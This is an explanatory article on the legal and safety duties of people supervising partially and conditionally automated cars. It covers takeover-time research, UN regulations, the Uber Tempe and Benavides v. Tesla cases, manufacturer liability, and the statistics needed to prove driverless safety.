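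On a motorway, this warning can therefore come sooner than the 5 seconds that Regulation No. 171 allows in hands-on driving. At 120 km/h, the car would travel 117 metres before the warning instead of 167. The two rules cover different directions of gaze, but it is odd that the rule for all drivers is stricter about a phone in the lap than the rule for people supervising a semi-autonomous system.

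Privacy critics object to a camera that watches the driver's face on every journey. They worry that manufacturers, insurers or the police will eventually want the data. EU law requires the system to process the data inside the car, delete it immediately afterwards, and keep it from third parties. A camera that meets these requirements is much less intrusive than one that sends video to the manufacturer.

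Drivers cannot check whether their own car complies with European law on cabin cameras. They have some reason for distrust, because in January 2025 the US Federal Trade Commission took action against General Motors for sharing drivers' location and driving behaviour without proper consent. That case involved neither cabin cameras nor European law, but it shows that a manufacturer may use data that drivers did not know they were giving away. Independent inspection of the software would address the concern better than a promise in the owner's manual.

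Deleting the data can also hurt drivers, because after a crash the distraction warning system will probably have no images that could clear someone wrongly accused of looking away.

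## Being ready to take over without watching

A level 3 user may stop watching the road but must stay able to take over. Driver assistance cannot offer the same freedom. As the introduction to UN Regulation No. 171 explains (EUR-Lex text), only an automated driving system can, by definition, manage every situation reasonably expected in its operating domain without the driver's help.

Germany and Japan also expect the person to notice obvious trouble. *Automated Driving Roles*, a glossary of terms from different legal systems, lists a similar definition from China, under which a level 3 user must be able to recognise an evident vehicle failure as well as a takeover request. Under Swiss law, by contrast, a driver using an approved motorway system must be ready to resume driving when requested but does not have to monitor the road or the vehicle continuously.

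### What the person may do

| Activity | Usual position at level 3 |
|---|---|
| Reading email or watching a film on the car's own screen | Allowed where national law lets the driver look away |
| Using a hand-held phone | Varies: allowed in Japan, doubtful in Germany |
| Sleeping | Forbidden |
| Leaving the driver's seat or unfastening the belt | Forbidden |
| Being drunk or unlicensed | Forbidden, as in any car |

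The car enforces some of these limits itself. *UN Regulation No. 157* (2023), which now covers automated lane keeping at up to 130 km/h, requires a takeover request if the driver unfastens the belt or is out of the seat for more than a second. The system must also check for signs that the driver is awake, such as blinking, deliberate head or body movements, or use of the controls. If it has found fewer than two kinds of sign in the last 30 seconds, it must warn the driver. If the warning continues for 15 seconds, it must issue a takeover request.

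A driver who dozes off at 130 km/h could therefore travel for 45 seconds, or 1.6 km, before the request to take over. The rules for level 2 are far stricter, requiring the car to begin stopping within 18 seconds of the driver looking away. The longer delay is reasonable as long as the system is driving competently, but a driver who has just woken up will be poorly prepared to take over.

Some people will ignore the limits. Hua, Antona-Makoshi and Neurauter (2025) consider misuse highly likely in *Status and Challenges of Level 3 Automated Driving Systems*, a review from Virginia Tech. The review's funders include General Motors and the insurer State Farm. It cites one study that found a 3.38% rate of sleeping during level 3 driving, and another in which two participants changed their seating position. Neither finding shows how owners would behave after a year with such a car.

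### A handover second by second

Suppose a driver is reading on the car's screen at 130 km/h, or 36.1 metres a second, when the system detects rain too heavy for it to continue. Bad weather is one of the Regulation's examples of an "unplanned event", along with roadworks, missing lane markings and a load falling from a truck. If the driver does not respond and the car holds its speed until it begins to stop, the handover goes as follows:

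1. **At 0 seconds,** the system issues a takeover request, with a visual signal and a sound or vibration. The car's screen stops showing whatever the driver was reading. The system keeps driving, and also runs the wipers, lights and demisting so that the driver will be able to see out.
2. **By 4 seconds (144 metres),** the request becomes more intense and must include something the driver can feel, such as a vibration or a tug on the seat belt.
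3. **At 10 seconds (361 metres),** the car may begin its own stop, which the Regulation calls a minimum risk manoeuvre. It switches on the hazard lights.
4. **At about 19 seconds (524 metres),** the car comes to rest. This assumes braking at 4 metres per second squared, the most that the Regulation normally allows for this manoeuvre.

The driver can take over at any time. If they do so by taking hold of the wheel, the system must also confirm that they are attentive, for example because they are looking at the road or the mirrors.

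A motorway exit is a "planned event" because the system knows about it in advance. The system must ask the driver to take over early enough for the car to stop before the exit if nobody responds, which in this example means at least 524 metres before the exit.

Manufacturers have designed the takeover sequence differently. According to Hua and colleagues, Mercedes-Benz's Drive Pilot shows messages on both screens, lights the steering wheel red, sounds a chime and tightens the seat belt. If the driver does not respond within ten seconds, the car stops in its lane and contacts the emergency services. BMW's system also stops the car in its lane. Honda's could change lanes to reach the shoulder, and Honda did not publish a time limit for the driver's response.

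### When there are not ten seconds

The ten-second minimum does not apply to severe failures. The car may begin its stop immediately if an essential part such as the system's control unit fails, the vehicle loses power, its brakes fail or a tyre suddenly loses pressure. The system may then be unable to meet all its usual requirements, although it must still try to make a safe handover possible. A fallback user has the least time to prepare in these cases, even though they may be needed most.

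Sudden hazards also leave too little time. At 130 km/h, the system would have to recognise a stationary object 361 metres away to give ten seconds' warning. If a load falls onto the road 100 metres ahead, the car will reach it in less than three seconds, and a person who is reading can't be expected to help.

The system therefore has to deal with such hazards itself. United Nations rules define a collision risk as imminent if the car could not avoid the collision by braking at less than 5 metres per second squared. At 130 km/h, this includes any stationary object in the car's path within about 130 metres. The system must brake or swerve without waiting for the driver, who would be responsible for doing so at level 2.

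### How long people take

In 2019, Zhang and colleagues published a meta-analysis of 129 studies of drivers taking over from automation. The average takeover time was about 2.7 seconds, but averages for different groups and conditions ranged from 0.7 to almost 20 seconds. People took longer if they were holding a device or doing something that occupied their eyes. They were faster if the situation was urgent or if they had already practised a takeover in the same experiment. Times also varied more within groups that had longer averages, so a slow average usually means some people took much longer than the average.

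An average of 2.7 seconds is well under ten, but researchers usually stop timing when the driver first steers, brakes or switches the system off. A person can do any of these before understanding what is happening on the road.

Kuehn and colleagues (2017), working for German insurers, measured the stages separately in a driving simulator. It took 3 to 4 seconds for 90% of heavily distracted drivers to look at the road, 7 to 8 seconds for 90% to switch off the automation, and 12 to 15 seconds for 90% to check the mirror and the speedometer. Most of these drivers could take control within ten seconds, but many needed longer to find out what was behind them or how fast they were going.

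Other research shows that drivers recover slowly. Hua and colleagues describe a 2014 simulator study by Merat and colleagues, in which drivers typically took 10 to 15 seconds to resume control and up to 40 seconds to control the car steadily. They were slow partly because the automation switched off at unpredictable times. People respond faster on real roads than in simulators, and faster still after several rides. Even so, Pipkorn and colleagues (2024) found that drivers' attention to the road ahead took at least 15 seconds to return to its level in normal driving.

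Average response times also don't show how long the slowest people take. Eriksson and Stanton (2017) asked 26 people to take over driving in a simulator at 70 miles per hour, with nothing urgent happening. The median response time was 4.6 seconds when they had nothing else to do and 6.1 seconds when they were reading, but the slowest response took almost 26 seconds. Participants had no deadline, so some may have taken their time.

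The table converts these times into distances at a constant 130 km/h.

| What has happened | Time after the request | Distance |
|---|---|---|
| Average takeover, Zhang and colleagues | 2.7 s | 98 m |
| 90% of distracted drivers have switched off the automation, Kuehn and colleagues | 7–8 s | 253–289 m |
| Car may begin its own stop, Regulation No. 157 | 10 s | 361 m |
| 90% of distracted drivers have checked mirror and speed, Kuehn and colleagues | 12–15 s | 433–542 m |
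| Slowest driver takes over, Eriksson and Stanton | 26 s | 939 m |
| Steady control after an unpredictable handover, Merat and colleagues | Up to 40 s | Up to 1,444 m |

In the motorway example, a driver who needed 26 seconds would find that the car had already stopped. The automatic stop protects drivers who respond slowly, as long as the system still works and the stopping place is safe. Someone who takes the wheel after three seconds may be in more danger, because the system then switches off and they lose the other seven seconds they could have spent looking around while it kept driving.

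Speed is therefore a poor measure of a good takeover. Hua and colleagues cite a 2020 study by Lin and colleagues, in which drivers with less time took over sooner but less effectively. About 7 seconds seemed acceptable, and drivers performed best with more than 10. In another study, red cabin lighting used as a warning shortened reaction times but did not improve how well people took over.

The review concludes that there is no universally accepted safe takeover time. Ten seconds can be enough for a simple blocked road, as Heinrich and colleagues found in 2025, but may be too short for someone absorbed in a tablet or for a complicated junction. Researchers also disagree about whether other activities always do harm. One 2023 study suggested that continuing with a task might help people build and keep an understanding of the scene.

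Drivers would probably take over better if they spent more time watching the road and got more practice driving by hand. But a driver who has to watch the road loses most of the benefit of level 3.

### What UN Regulation No. 185 requires

UN Regulation No. 185, which can't take effect before 30 January 2027, divides automated features into two kinds. According to *The UN GTR for ADS*, an article by the vehicle-security company AUTOCRYPT, ADSF-1 features need a fallback user and ADSF-2 features do not. An ADSF-1 system must check that the fallback user is ready before it transfers control. If nobody is available or the user doesn't respond, the car must bring itself to a "mitigated risk condition", the new rules' term for a minimal risk condition.

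The user must also be "suitably engaged" before taking over. Judging by the amendments GlobalAutoRegs summarises, the current text tests this by steering wheel contact and by gaze towards the "driving task relevant area". April 2026 guidance listed by GlobalAutoRegs would divide that area into the windscreen, the side windows, the three mirrors and the instrument display. The user might have to look at one or several of these zones, depending on the feature and the situation. The level 2 rules count looking at the instrument panel as looking away, but a driver about to take over has good reason to check their speed.

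The Regulation relies less on fixed limits than No. 157 does. The co-chair of the drafting group said it depends more on the manufacturer's safety case and on monitoring cars in use than on strict pass/fail tests, according to the meeting records in GlobalAutoRegs' *Draft Guidance and Interpretation Document for the ADS Regulations*. This fits the research showing that the time people need to take over varies with the road and with what they were doing. But outsiders can check a ten-second minimum more easily than a manufacturer's argument that its handover is long enough.

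Official guidance should eventually make the requirements more specific, but it won't be adopted before March 2027, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Proposal for Guidance and Interpretation document* (2026).

Canada, Finland, the Netherlands, Norway and the European Transport Safety Council already want to tighten the handover rules. Their proposals, which GlobalAutoRegs lists for a meeting in Sydney in October 2026, would make several changes:

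- The car would have to suspend films and other activities that it had allowed only because it was driving itself, as No. 157 already requires.
- Warnings would have to become stronger if the user was not responding as expected.
- The user would have to be in a position to operate the controls, instead of merely touching the wheel, and would have to show an appropriate response to the handover.
- The system would give up control gradually, and could take more of it back if the car began to respond unsafely.
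- An ADSF-1 system would have to make a safe stop if there was not enough time for a handover.

The gradual transfer is the most useful of these for a driver who grabs the wheel too early, because the system would no longer switch off just when the driver understood the situation least. But it could cause new confusion if drivers could not tell how much of the steering they controlled. Researchers would need to test it with people who had been reading or watching a film.

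None of these changes is in force. The working group that will consider them will first meet in The Hague from 7 to 11 December 2026 and has until January 2029 to deliver its amendments, so manufacturers may get their first approvals under the current text.

### Whether to skip level 3

Some companies decided years ago that no one should have to take over at short notice. Google's self-driving project, now Waymo, lent employees cars that could drive themselves on motorways and told them to keep watching. Cameras recorded them putting on make-up, using their phones and, in one case, sleeping. The company gave up on handovers and aimed for cars that needed no human driver. In 2017 Ford also planned to skip level 3, after its engineers dozed off while supervising test cars.

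Both groups were supposed to be watching the road, so these experiences, though often cited against level 3, are better evidence against relying on supervision, as level 2 does. Waymo's other argument applies more directly to level 3. John Krafcik, the company's chief executive at the time, said people who had stopped paying attention found it hard to take over because they had lost track of what was happening around them. The simulator studies support this.

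The case for level 3 is that drivers get time back while the car deals with sudden hazards and stops itself if they don't respond to a request to take over. The driver is needed mainly when the car reaches the limits of the conditions it can handle, which the system can often predict, such as the end of a traffic jam. Manufacturers can also gain experience on a few well-understood roads before attempting more.

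Crash records can't yet settle the matter. Hua and colleagues found no crashes involving Mercedes-Benz's or BMW's level 3 systems in the US regulator's data up to June 2025, but the systems had been driven too little in the US for that to mean much. BMW offered its system only in Germany, and Mercedes-Benz's operated in just two US states, at low speeds.

In August 2025 the review predicted that more manufacturers would soon adopt level 3, but within months Mercedes-Benz and BMW announced that they would drop it.

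| Manufacturer | Level 3 system | Position |
|---|---|---|
| Honda | Traffic Jam Pilot, up to about 50 km/h | Leased 100 cars in Japan from 2021, then ended production of the model |
| Mercedes-Benz | Drive Pilot, up to 60 km/h at launch and later 95 km/h in Germany | Announced withdrawal in early 2026 |
| BMW | Personal Pilot L3, up to 60 km/h | Announced withdrawal in early 2026 |
| General Motors | Eyes-off motorway driving | Announced in October 2025 for sale from 2028 |
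| Changan (Deepal) and BAIC (Arcfox) | Up to 50 and 80 km/h | Received China's first permits in December 2025, for named fleets |

The low demand for the two German systems is unsurprising, because they worked mostly in slow traffic on mapped motorways, while hands-off level 2 systems cost less and could be used at full motorway speed. Carmakers sold about 2 million cars with such level 2 systems in 2023. The withdrawals therefore show that buyers would not pay enough for a limited feature, but they are little evidence of whether people can take over safely.

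Ford has reversed its earlier position and plans to offer eyes-off driving in 2028, the same year as General Motors. China has issued a national standard, GB 44721-2026, with safety requirements for levels 3 and 4.

A stronger objection to level 3 is that a car that must stop itself safely whenever nobody responds already needs much of the equipment of a level 4 car, so the manufacturer might as well build a level 4 car. The main saving with level 3 is that the car may stop in its lane. This is tolerable in a traffic jam, because the cars behind are moving slowly. At 60 km/h, the car also travels only 167 metres in ten seconds, and then needs another 35 metres to stop.

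At 130 km/h, a stationary car in a motorway lane is a serious hazard, so a level 3 feature for higher speeds must be able to reach the hard shoulder by itself. Regulation No. 157 now allows the car to change lanes for this purpose. Level 3 is therefore most convincing as a slow-traffic feature, but buyers have shown least interest in that version.

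## Judging after a crash whether the duty was met

When a car crashes while a system is steering it, investigators have to work out what the person at the wheel should have been doing, and whether doing it would have helped. They can ask six questions in order:

1. Which mode was on, and what did it leave to the human?
2. What did the company tell the person, and what did it or the law require of them?
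3. What could the person see, and from what moment?
4. How long did that leave them to act?
5. Would an attentive person have prevented the harm?
6. Did the design of the system, or the way the company ran it, make inattention likely?

Investigators who ignore the system's design will blame the human whenever an ideal supervisor would have coped, but considering only the design will excuse people who knew their job and chose not to do it.

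### The death of Elaine Herzberg

On the night of 18 March 2018, an Uber self-driving test car killed Elaine Herzberg, 49, as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The fullest account is *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), by the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the US agency that investigates transport accidents. The NTSB does not assign legal blame, and federal law bars the use of its reports in lawsuits for damages.

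Uber's system had been driving for 19 minutes. Uber had designed it to do all the driving on a mapped route, but it was unfinished, so the operator in the driver's seat, Rafaela Vasquez, had to monitor it.

Vasquez almost certainly knew what the job required. Uber told its operators to watch the road and the system, keep their hands hovering over the wheel and a foot over the brake, and take control in an emergency. It also banned phones. Vasquez had completed the company's training, which included practice with jaywalking pedestrians, and had driven this route 73 times with the system on.

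| Seconds before impact | Car and system | Vasquez |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | Travelling at about 44 mph | Looks down towards the centre console |
| 5.6 | Radar detects Herzberg about 350 feet ahead and labels her a vehicle | Looking down |
| 3.9 | Car leaves a curve, 243 feet from the point of impact | Looking down |
| 1.2 | System recognises an imminent collision and holds off braking for one second | Looking down |
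| 1 | Still holding off | Looks up |
| 0.2 | Sounds an alert and plans a gentle slowdown | Looking at the road |
| 0.02 | Travelling at 39 mph | Starts to steer left |

The system kept reclassifying Herzberg as a vehicle, a bicycle or an unknown object. Each change discarded the record of where she had been, so the software could not detect that she was crossing. Uber had deliberately delayed emergency braking by one second to avoid braking violently for false alarms. The operator was supposed to deal with the emergency during that second, but the car gave no alert.

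How early Vasquez could have seen Herzberg was disputed. In the dashboard video, Herzberg appears only about two seconds before the impact, which suggests that nobody could have reacted in time. Sheila Polk, a county attorney who reviewed the case, doubted the video and asked for an expert analysis of what the person in the driver's seat "would or should have seen" (Polk, 2019). NTSB investigators who visited the road at the same time of night found it much brighter than it looked on camera. In a police test, an officer could see a stand-in for Herzberg from 637 feet away, but the officer was driving at 5 mph and knew what to look for.

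The NTSB took into account that drivers in a curve rarely look far outside their lane. It calculated that full braking within 1.9 seconds of leaving the curve would have stopped the car in time, and that an attentive operator would have had 2 to 4 seconds to respond. The 1.9-second limit looks a little too strict. At the braking rate the police measured, a car travelling at 44 mph stops in about 70 feet, so Vasquez could have travelled another 173 feet, or 2.7 seconds, after the curve before braking and still stopped in time.

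Braking might have saved Herzberg even if it began too late to stop the car before it reached her. Volvo, which built the car, simulated the crash with its own automatic emergency braking, which would have started 1.4 seconds before impact. The braking avoided the collision in 17 of 20 variations because slowing the car gave the pedestrian time to walk clear. Uber kept that feature switched off whenever its own system was driving.

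The NTSB concluded that an attentive operator would probably have avoided the crash or made it less severe. Visual Expert, a website on human factors, objects that this contradicts the agency's own account of how poorly people supervise automation. The objection is partly right, because the NTSB's calculation is for someone who brakes on seeing a hazard, whereas a supervisor may first wait to see whether the car will brake. The test-track drivers who crashed while looking at the obstacle had waited in this way. Two seconds of waiting would have used up most of the margin. But an operator looking at the road with a foot over the brake would have had a far better chance than one looking at a phone.

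Uber had also made inattention more likely. About five months before the crash, it cut its crews from two people to one. It knew that operators used their phones, having caught 18 of them in the eleven months to February 2018, but it rarely reviewed the video from the camera facing each operator. While the car was moving on public roads that night, Vasquez spent 34% of the time looking down, once for 26.5 seconds. Under the current UN rules for driver assistance, a car would have to begin stopping itself after 18 seconds of looking away.

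The NTSB named Vasquez's failure to monitor as the probable cause. It also listed contributing causes: Uber's weak risk assessment, its poor oversight of operators, its lack of measures against their complacency, Herzberg's crossing outside a crosswalk, and Arizona's lax supervision of testing.

### The criminal case

Prosecutors charged Vasquez with negligent homicide in September 2020. In July 2023 she pleaded guilty to the lesser crime of endangerment, and the judge sentenced her to three years of supervised probation, according to NHPR's *Backup driver of an autonomous Uber pleads guilty to endangerment* (2023). The prosecutor told the court that Vasquez had "one job and one job only". The defence replied that a crash was a matter of "not if but when" because Uber had put her in the car without a second employee.

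The two sides also disagreed about which phone Vasquez was looking at. Records showed that her personal phone had been streaming a television show throughout the trip. Her lawyers said that phone was on the passenger seat and she had been looking at a work messaging program on another one. The difference might affect how harshly one judges her and what one concludes about Uber's expectations of staff working alone, but in both versions she was not watching the road.

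Uber faced no charges. Polk found "no basis for criminal liability" for the company in a one-page letter, but gave no reasons. Uber had already settled with Herzberg's family within two weeks of her death, avoiding a court precedent on liability, as Fortune (2018) pointed out. Because of the settlement and the plea, no jury decided how much responsibility Uber bore.

*Navigating Autonomous Vehicles Levels*, an article on the Arizona State Law Journal's website, treats the car as level 3 and asks whether anyone could reasonably be expected to respond instantly. That would be a good defence for someone allowed to look away until the car alerted them. Vasquez had to watch throughout, and she would have had seconds to respond if she had been watching.

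### Benavides v. Tesla

On 25 April 2019, George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S home through Key Largo, Florida, when he dropped his phone and bent down to find it. The car went through a junction at 62 mph and hit a parked SUV, which struck the two people standing beside it. Naibel Benavides Leon, 22, died, and her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo, suffered severe injuries.

The U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida's *Omnibus Order on Motion for Summary Judgment and Daubert Motions* (2025) lists the facts both sides accepted. Autopilot, a level 2 system, was on. McGee, the driver, was pressing the accelerator, which overrode the system's 45 mph limit for that road while the car kept steering. The two sides disagreed about whether pressing the accelerator also switched off the automatic braking.

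The car told drivers to keep their hands on the wheel every time they turned on the steering feature. The manual, which McGee may or may not have read, said the feature was only for highways and limited-access roads. A message 66 seconds before the crash warned him that the cruise control would not brake. McGee acknowledged that he knew it was his job to watch for stop signs, and that Autopilot did not make the car self-driving. He also testified that he thought it would stop for a parked car.

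McGee said he would have had a clear view of the junction from at least 1,000 feet away if he had looked up. At 62 mph, he would have covered that distance in 11 seconds, and he could have waited about nine seconds before he needed to brake firmly. Both sides agreed that a driver doing his job could have avoided the crash or made it less severe.

Tesla said the accident was "caused by a distracted driver", in a statement quoted by Fortune (2025). The case so far fits that description, but the evidence about the design complicates it. Tesla let drivers use Autopilot on roads for which its own manual said the feature was unsuitable. The car detected the stop sign, the parked SUV and a pedestrian, but gave no audible alert and did not brake. In the three months McGee had owned the car, it had withdrawn Autopilot 23 times because he was inattentive, each time recording a "strikeout". He often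 got Autopilot back by pulling over, shifting into park and then into drive. Tesla recorded all this and did little to restrict his use.

The plaintiffs' experts also conceded that McGee might have reached for his phone even without Autopilot, and that other drivers have run that stop sign in ordinary cars. They agreed that making Autopilot unavailable on that road would not have stopped him from accelerating.

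Judge Beth Bloom let the claims of defective design and failure to warn go to trial and dismissed those of defective manufacture and negligent misrepresentation. She wrote that McGee's admission that he was driving unsafely did not automatically make him solely responsible (Stempel, 2025). The defence law firm WSHB describes two tests that the jury could apply to the design. Under the first, jurors decide whether the car was as safe as an ordinary consumer would expect. Under the second, they weigh its risks against its benefits, including whether a feasible alternative, such as blocking Autopilot on unsuitable roads, would have reduced foreseeable misuse.

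### The verdict and the appeal

In August 2025 the jury assigned 67% of the fault to McGee and 33% to Tesla, and valued the victims' losses at about $129 million. Tesla owed its share of that, $19.5 million to Benavides Leon's estate and $23.1 million to Angulo, plus $200 million in punitive damages, according to Claims Journal's *Judge Upholds $243M Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash* (2026). McGee had settled with the plaintiffs separately and was not a defendant.

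Tesla asked Judge Bloom to overturn the verdict or order a new trial, arguing that the verdict lacked reliable expert evidence and that the design-defect theories were legally invalid. Bloom refused in February 2026, finding that the trial evidence "more than supports" the verdict, according to Insurance Journal (2026).

Tesla then appealed to the Eleventh Circuit, the federal appeals court for the region. The attorneys general of Florida, Alabama and Georgia backed the appeal in July 2026, according to Electrek's *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla’s $243M Autopilot crash verdict*. They asked the court to throw out the judgment or at least limit the punitive damages to three times the compensatory damages. That limit would be about $128 million if it were based on Tesla's share of the compensatory damages. If it were based on the victims' full losses, it would be about $387 million, which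 is well above the actual award and so would not reduce it.

Washington Legal Foundation's *WLF Asks Eleventh Circuit to Reverse Punitive Damages Award Against Tesla* (2026) argues that Tesla did nothing reprehensible and that the jury blamed mainly the driver. But punitive damages depend on how badly the company behaved, and a company with a third of the fault may still have behaved very badly, which weakens the second point. NetChoice, a technology trade association, objects that the jury judged a 2019 car by later industry standards. This objection is serious if true, although Tesla already had the technology in 2019 to block a feature on unsuitable roads.

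The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2026), which also supports Tesla, listed the appeal as pending during the summer. Osmonbekov reports that in late November Brian White, the injury lawyer who criticised Tesla's marketing to older drivers, was still citing the verdict as a possible precedent.

### California's case over the names

Advertising is part of what a company tells drivers, and it can contradict the manual. California's Department of Motor Vehicles brought a case against Tesla in 2022, alleging that the names "Autopilot" and "Full Self-Driving" and Tesla's claims about them misled customers. Tesla later added "Supervised" to the name "Full Self-Driving".

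In December 2025 the department adopted an administrative judge's finding that Tesla's marketing had broken state law. Electrek (2026) connects this ruling with the Florida verdict. The judge had proposed a 30-day suspension of Tesla's licences to make and sell cars in the state, but the department first gave the company time to comply. The department dropped the suspension in February 2026, after Tesla had stopped using "Autopilot" in its Californian marketing.

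The ruling does not show that misleading names caused any particular crash. A regulator can act against advertising that is likely to mislead, but an injured person has to connect the company's conduct to the injury. In the Florida case, there was no evidence that McGee had seen the commercial in which Tesla stated that the person in the driver's seat "is only there for legal reasons", but he had probably watched online videos about the car, including one of people driving with their hands off the wheel.

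### The moral crumple zone

A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish uses the term "moral crumple zone" for a person who takes the blame when an automated system fails, which protects the technology and the company behind it. That person is typically the nearest operator, who had little control over what the system did. Elish's examples include the operators at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979 and the pilots of Air France Flight 447, which crashed in 2009.

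The criminal case in Tempe fits Elish's idea well in that only Vasquez faced charges, although people at Uber had switched off the emergency braking, removed the second operator and left the videos unwatched. It fits less well in that Vasquez had a working brake pedal and a clear view. The idea applies most strongly when even an attentive person could have done little, which the NTSB found was probably not the case here.

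Both cars also signalled their own failure too late to help. Uber's system sounded its alert 0.2 seconds before impact, and Autopilot shut itself off 1.65 seconds before McGee hit the SUV. If investigators asked only who was in control at impact, they would name the human in both cases. They can avoid that mistake by examining the minute before the crash.

Civil courts have been less willing to hold only the driver responsible. Blaming the driver had worked for Tesla before. In the first trial over a fatal Autopilot crash, the driver had been drinking and the jury cleared the company, according to Marquette University Law School's *Tesla to Face Jury Trial over Autopilot Defects*. *Benavides* was the first such case in which the victim was a third party. The jury still put most of the fault on the driver, McGee, but it also ordered Tesla to pay damages.

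One reason for the contrast is that a civil jury can divide fault by percentage, while a criminal court has to decide whether the defendant committed the crime. A prosecutor charging a company must usually also tie the offence to what particular people decided, which is hard when the danger built up from many small decisions.

### Is it fair to impose a duty that people predictably fail?

Those who would hold the driver responsible argue that driver assistance is optional, that the car presents the conditions each time it is switched on, and that McGee understood them. They add that the driver has the last chance to prevent harm. Tesla's engineers could not have braked for McGee in the final five seconds, and the plaintiffs' own expert agreed that he was better placed than the company to avoid the crash. If the law excused inattention because it is common, drivers would have less reason to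 resist it.

The opposing argument is that the designer acts earlier than the driver, with more information, and for every car at once. Koopman writes that blaming supervisors unconditionally "flies in the face of what we know about automation complacency". Some people will use a system on the wrong roads, while drunk, or while looking at a phone. A manufacturer that can foresee such misuse should take reasonable steps to prevent it, even though it cannot prevent every case. If the car does something that no ordinary driver could correct, such as swerving suddenly, Koopman regards that as a design defect, not poor supervision.

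The argument for holding only the driver responsible is weakest where it relies on consent, because consent covers only the people who gave it, and Herzberg, Benavides Leon and Angulo had not. A warning on a screen may limit what the driver can claim from the manufacturer, but it is hard to see why it should limit a bystander's claim.

Whether an operator is to blame depends largely on whether they were unable to comply or only unlikely to. Nobody can be blamed for failing to do the impossible, and staying fully alert for hours while almost nothing happens may be close to impossible. But most people can avoid playing a television show on their phone. The NTSB describes Vasquez's behaviour both as deliberate distraction and as "a typical effect of automation complacency", and the two descriptions are compatible. An operator who gives in to a temptation isn't excused because many others will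 too, but the company has a strong reason to watch for such a common failure.

Koopman suggests two questions for crashes that people attribute to inattention: did the driver monitoring system detect it, and did the car then act to reduce the risk? In Tempe, the camera recorded Vasquez looking down, but nobody was checking, so detection failed. McGee's car had detected his inattention many times, but the penalty was so easy to reset that it hardly changed his behaviour. These questions identify what the company could have done about the driver's inattention, without excusing the driver.

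### Moving liability to the manufacturer

Koopman and the law professor William Widen go further, proposing that the law treat the computer as a driver that owes other road users the same duty of care as a human, and hold the manufacturer liable for the computer's negligence. The protection that Britain's *Automated Vehicles Act 2024* gives a user-in-charge does not cover someone supervising a level 2 system.

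The European Union is strengthening product liability with a new directive that covers products sold from 9 December 2026 and treats software as a product. Courts must consider how people can reasonably be expected to use the product. A manufacturer whose defective product injures someone cannot owe the victim less because a third party was also at fault. In a case like *Benavides*, the manufacturer would owe the victims' full losses and could then try to recover the driver's share, whereas in Florida the victims could collect only 33% of their losses from Tesla.

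Manufacturers reply that they would have to pay for drivers who speed, drink or defeat the cabin camera, that buyers would bear the cost, and that companies would hold back useful technology. The first complaint is reasonable if liability is automatic, but less so if the victim must still prove a defect. The concern about holding back technology is stronger for automatic emergency braking, which prevents many crashes, than for partial automation, for which IIHS found little evidence of a safety benefit. A rule could therefore be stricter for features that take over the driver's work than for those that only intervene when the driver fails.

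A Florida Senate bill, SB 1616, would instead have limited the liability of companies that make driver-assistance systems and allowed punitive damages only in certain circumstances, according to the Chinese news site 凤凰网's *Model S自动驾驶致路人死亡 特斯拉被判赔2.4亿美元！三州总检察长要求撤销判决* (2026). The bill stalled in committee on 13 March 2026, but its sponsor can reintroduce it in the next session.

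## Deciding that monitoring may stop

Many disputes about blame would not arise if nobody in the car had a duty to watch. A person can safely give up that duty only when five conditions hold:

1. The system detects and responds to everything relevant in its operating domain.
2. It recognises when it is about to leave that domain.
3. It reaches a minimal risk condition without help.
4. Evidence shows that the risk is acceptable with no human watching.
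5. Someone other than the person in the car accepts responsibility for the driving.

A manufacturer that calls a feature level 4 claims that the feature has the abilities in conditions 1 to 3, but only inside its operating domain. The label doesn't prove that the risk is acceptable or make anyone else responsible.

### What the car has to manage alone

"Everything relevant" includes much more than other traffic. A driverless car has to obey a police officer who waves it through a red light, and avoid driving over a fire hose across the road. In July 2026, NHTSA told developers a vehicle that "cannot safely interact with first responders is a danger to the general public", according to Law360's *NHTSA Says AVs Must Stop Interfering With First Responders*.

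There is no natural end to the list of things a car might have to respond to. At a UN meeting in May 2026, an expert from the group Sentient Futures proposed counting animals as road users in Regulation No. 185. GlobalAutoRegs' *Information on the amendments introduced in the draft a new United Nations* (2026) records that the draft already listed animal behaviours in as much detail as those of pedestrians and cyclists. Some experts wondered whether cars would then have to respond to insects. A car therefore needs a safe response to things it can't identify. Uber's test car in Tempe kept reclassifying Elaine Herzberg, but a system that slowed for anything solid moving towards its path would not have needed to classify her correctly.

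A car can easily detect the edge of a mapped area. Fog is harder to detect because it weakens the sensors the car would use. If a car needs 60 metres to stop but can see only 50 metres ahead, it must detect this and slow down at once.

Stopping safely also takes judgement. In October 2023, a human-driven car in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless Cruise car. The Cruise car hit her and stopped, then tried to pull over and dragged her about 20 feet. Pulling over is usually safer, but here it added to her injuries.

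A robotaxi passenger in Phoenix can sleep because the company sends the car only where it is designed to drive. The same car might not cope with a snowy street in Minneapolis, and a passenger couldn't tell that from how it drives in Phoenix. A Level 5 car, which no company has in service, would make watching optional wherever people can drive.

### How many miles without a death

In *Driving to Safety* (2016), Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the RAND Corporation calculated how far a fleet must drive to show that it is as safe as human drivers. Their benchmark was the US rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles.

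Suppose that fatal crashes happen independently, at a constant rate of r per mile. The probability of having none in n miles is e^(−rn). If a fleet has had none, the 95% upper bound on its rate is the value of r that makes this probability 5%:

e^(−rn) = 0.05, so r = 2.996/n, or about 3/n

For an upper bound of 1.09 per 100 million miles, n has to be about 275 million miles. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 mph would take 12.5 years to cover that distance.

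This assumes a perfect record. With one fatal crash, the fleet would need about 435 million miles, and with two, about 578 million. Even a very safe fleet could easily have one:

| True fatal crash rate of the fleet | Expected fatal crashes in 275 million miles | Chance of having none |
|---|---|---|
| Same as the human yardstick | 3.0 | 5% |
| Half | 1.5 | 22% |
| One-tenth | 0.3 | 74% |

A fleet exactly as safe as human drivers would therefore pass this test only one time in 20, and a fleet twice as safe would usually fail it, so failing doesn't show that a fleet is dangerous. Measuring a fleet's fatal crash rate to within 20% would require about 96 fatal crashes, which would take 8.8 billion miles at the human rate.

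Less serious crashes are more common than fatal ones, so their rate can be measured much sooner. That rate is an imperfect substitute for the fatal crash rate, because a system could be excellent at avoiding minor collisions in city traffic and still have a rare fault that kills people at high speed.

### Why miles with a safety driver are not enough

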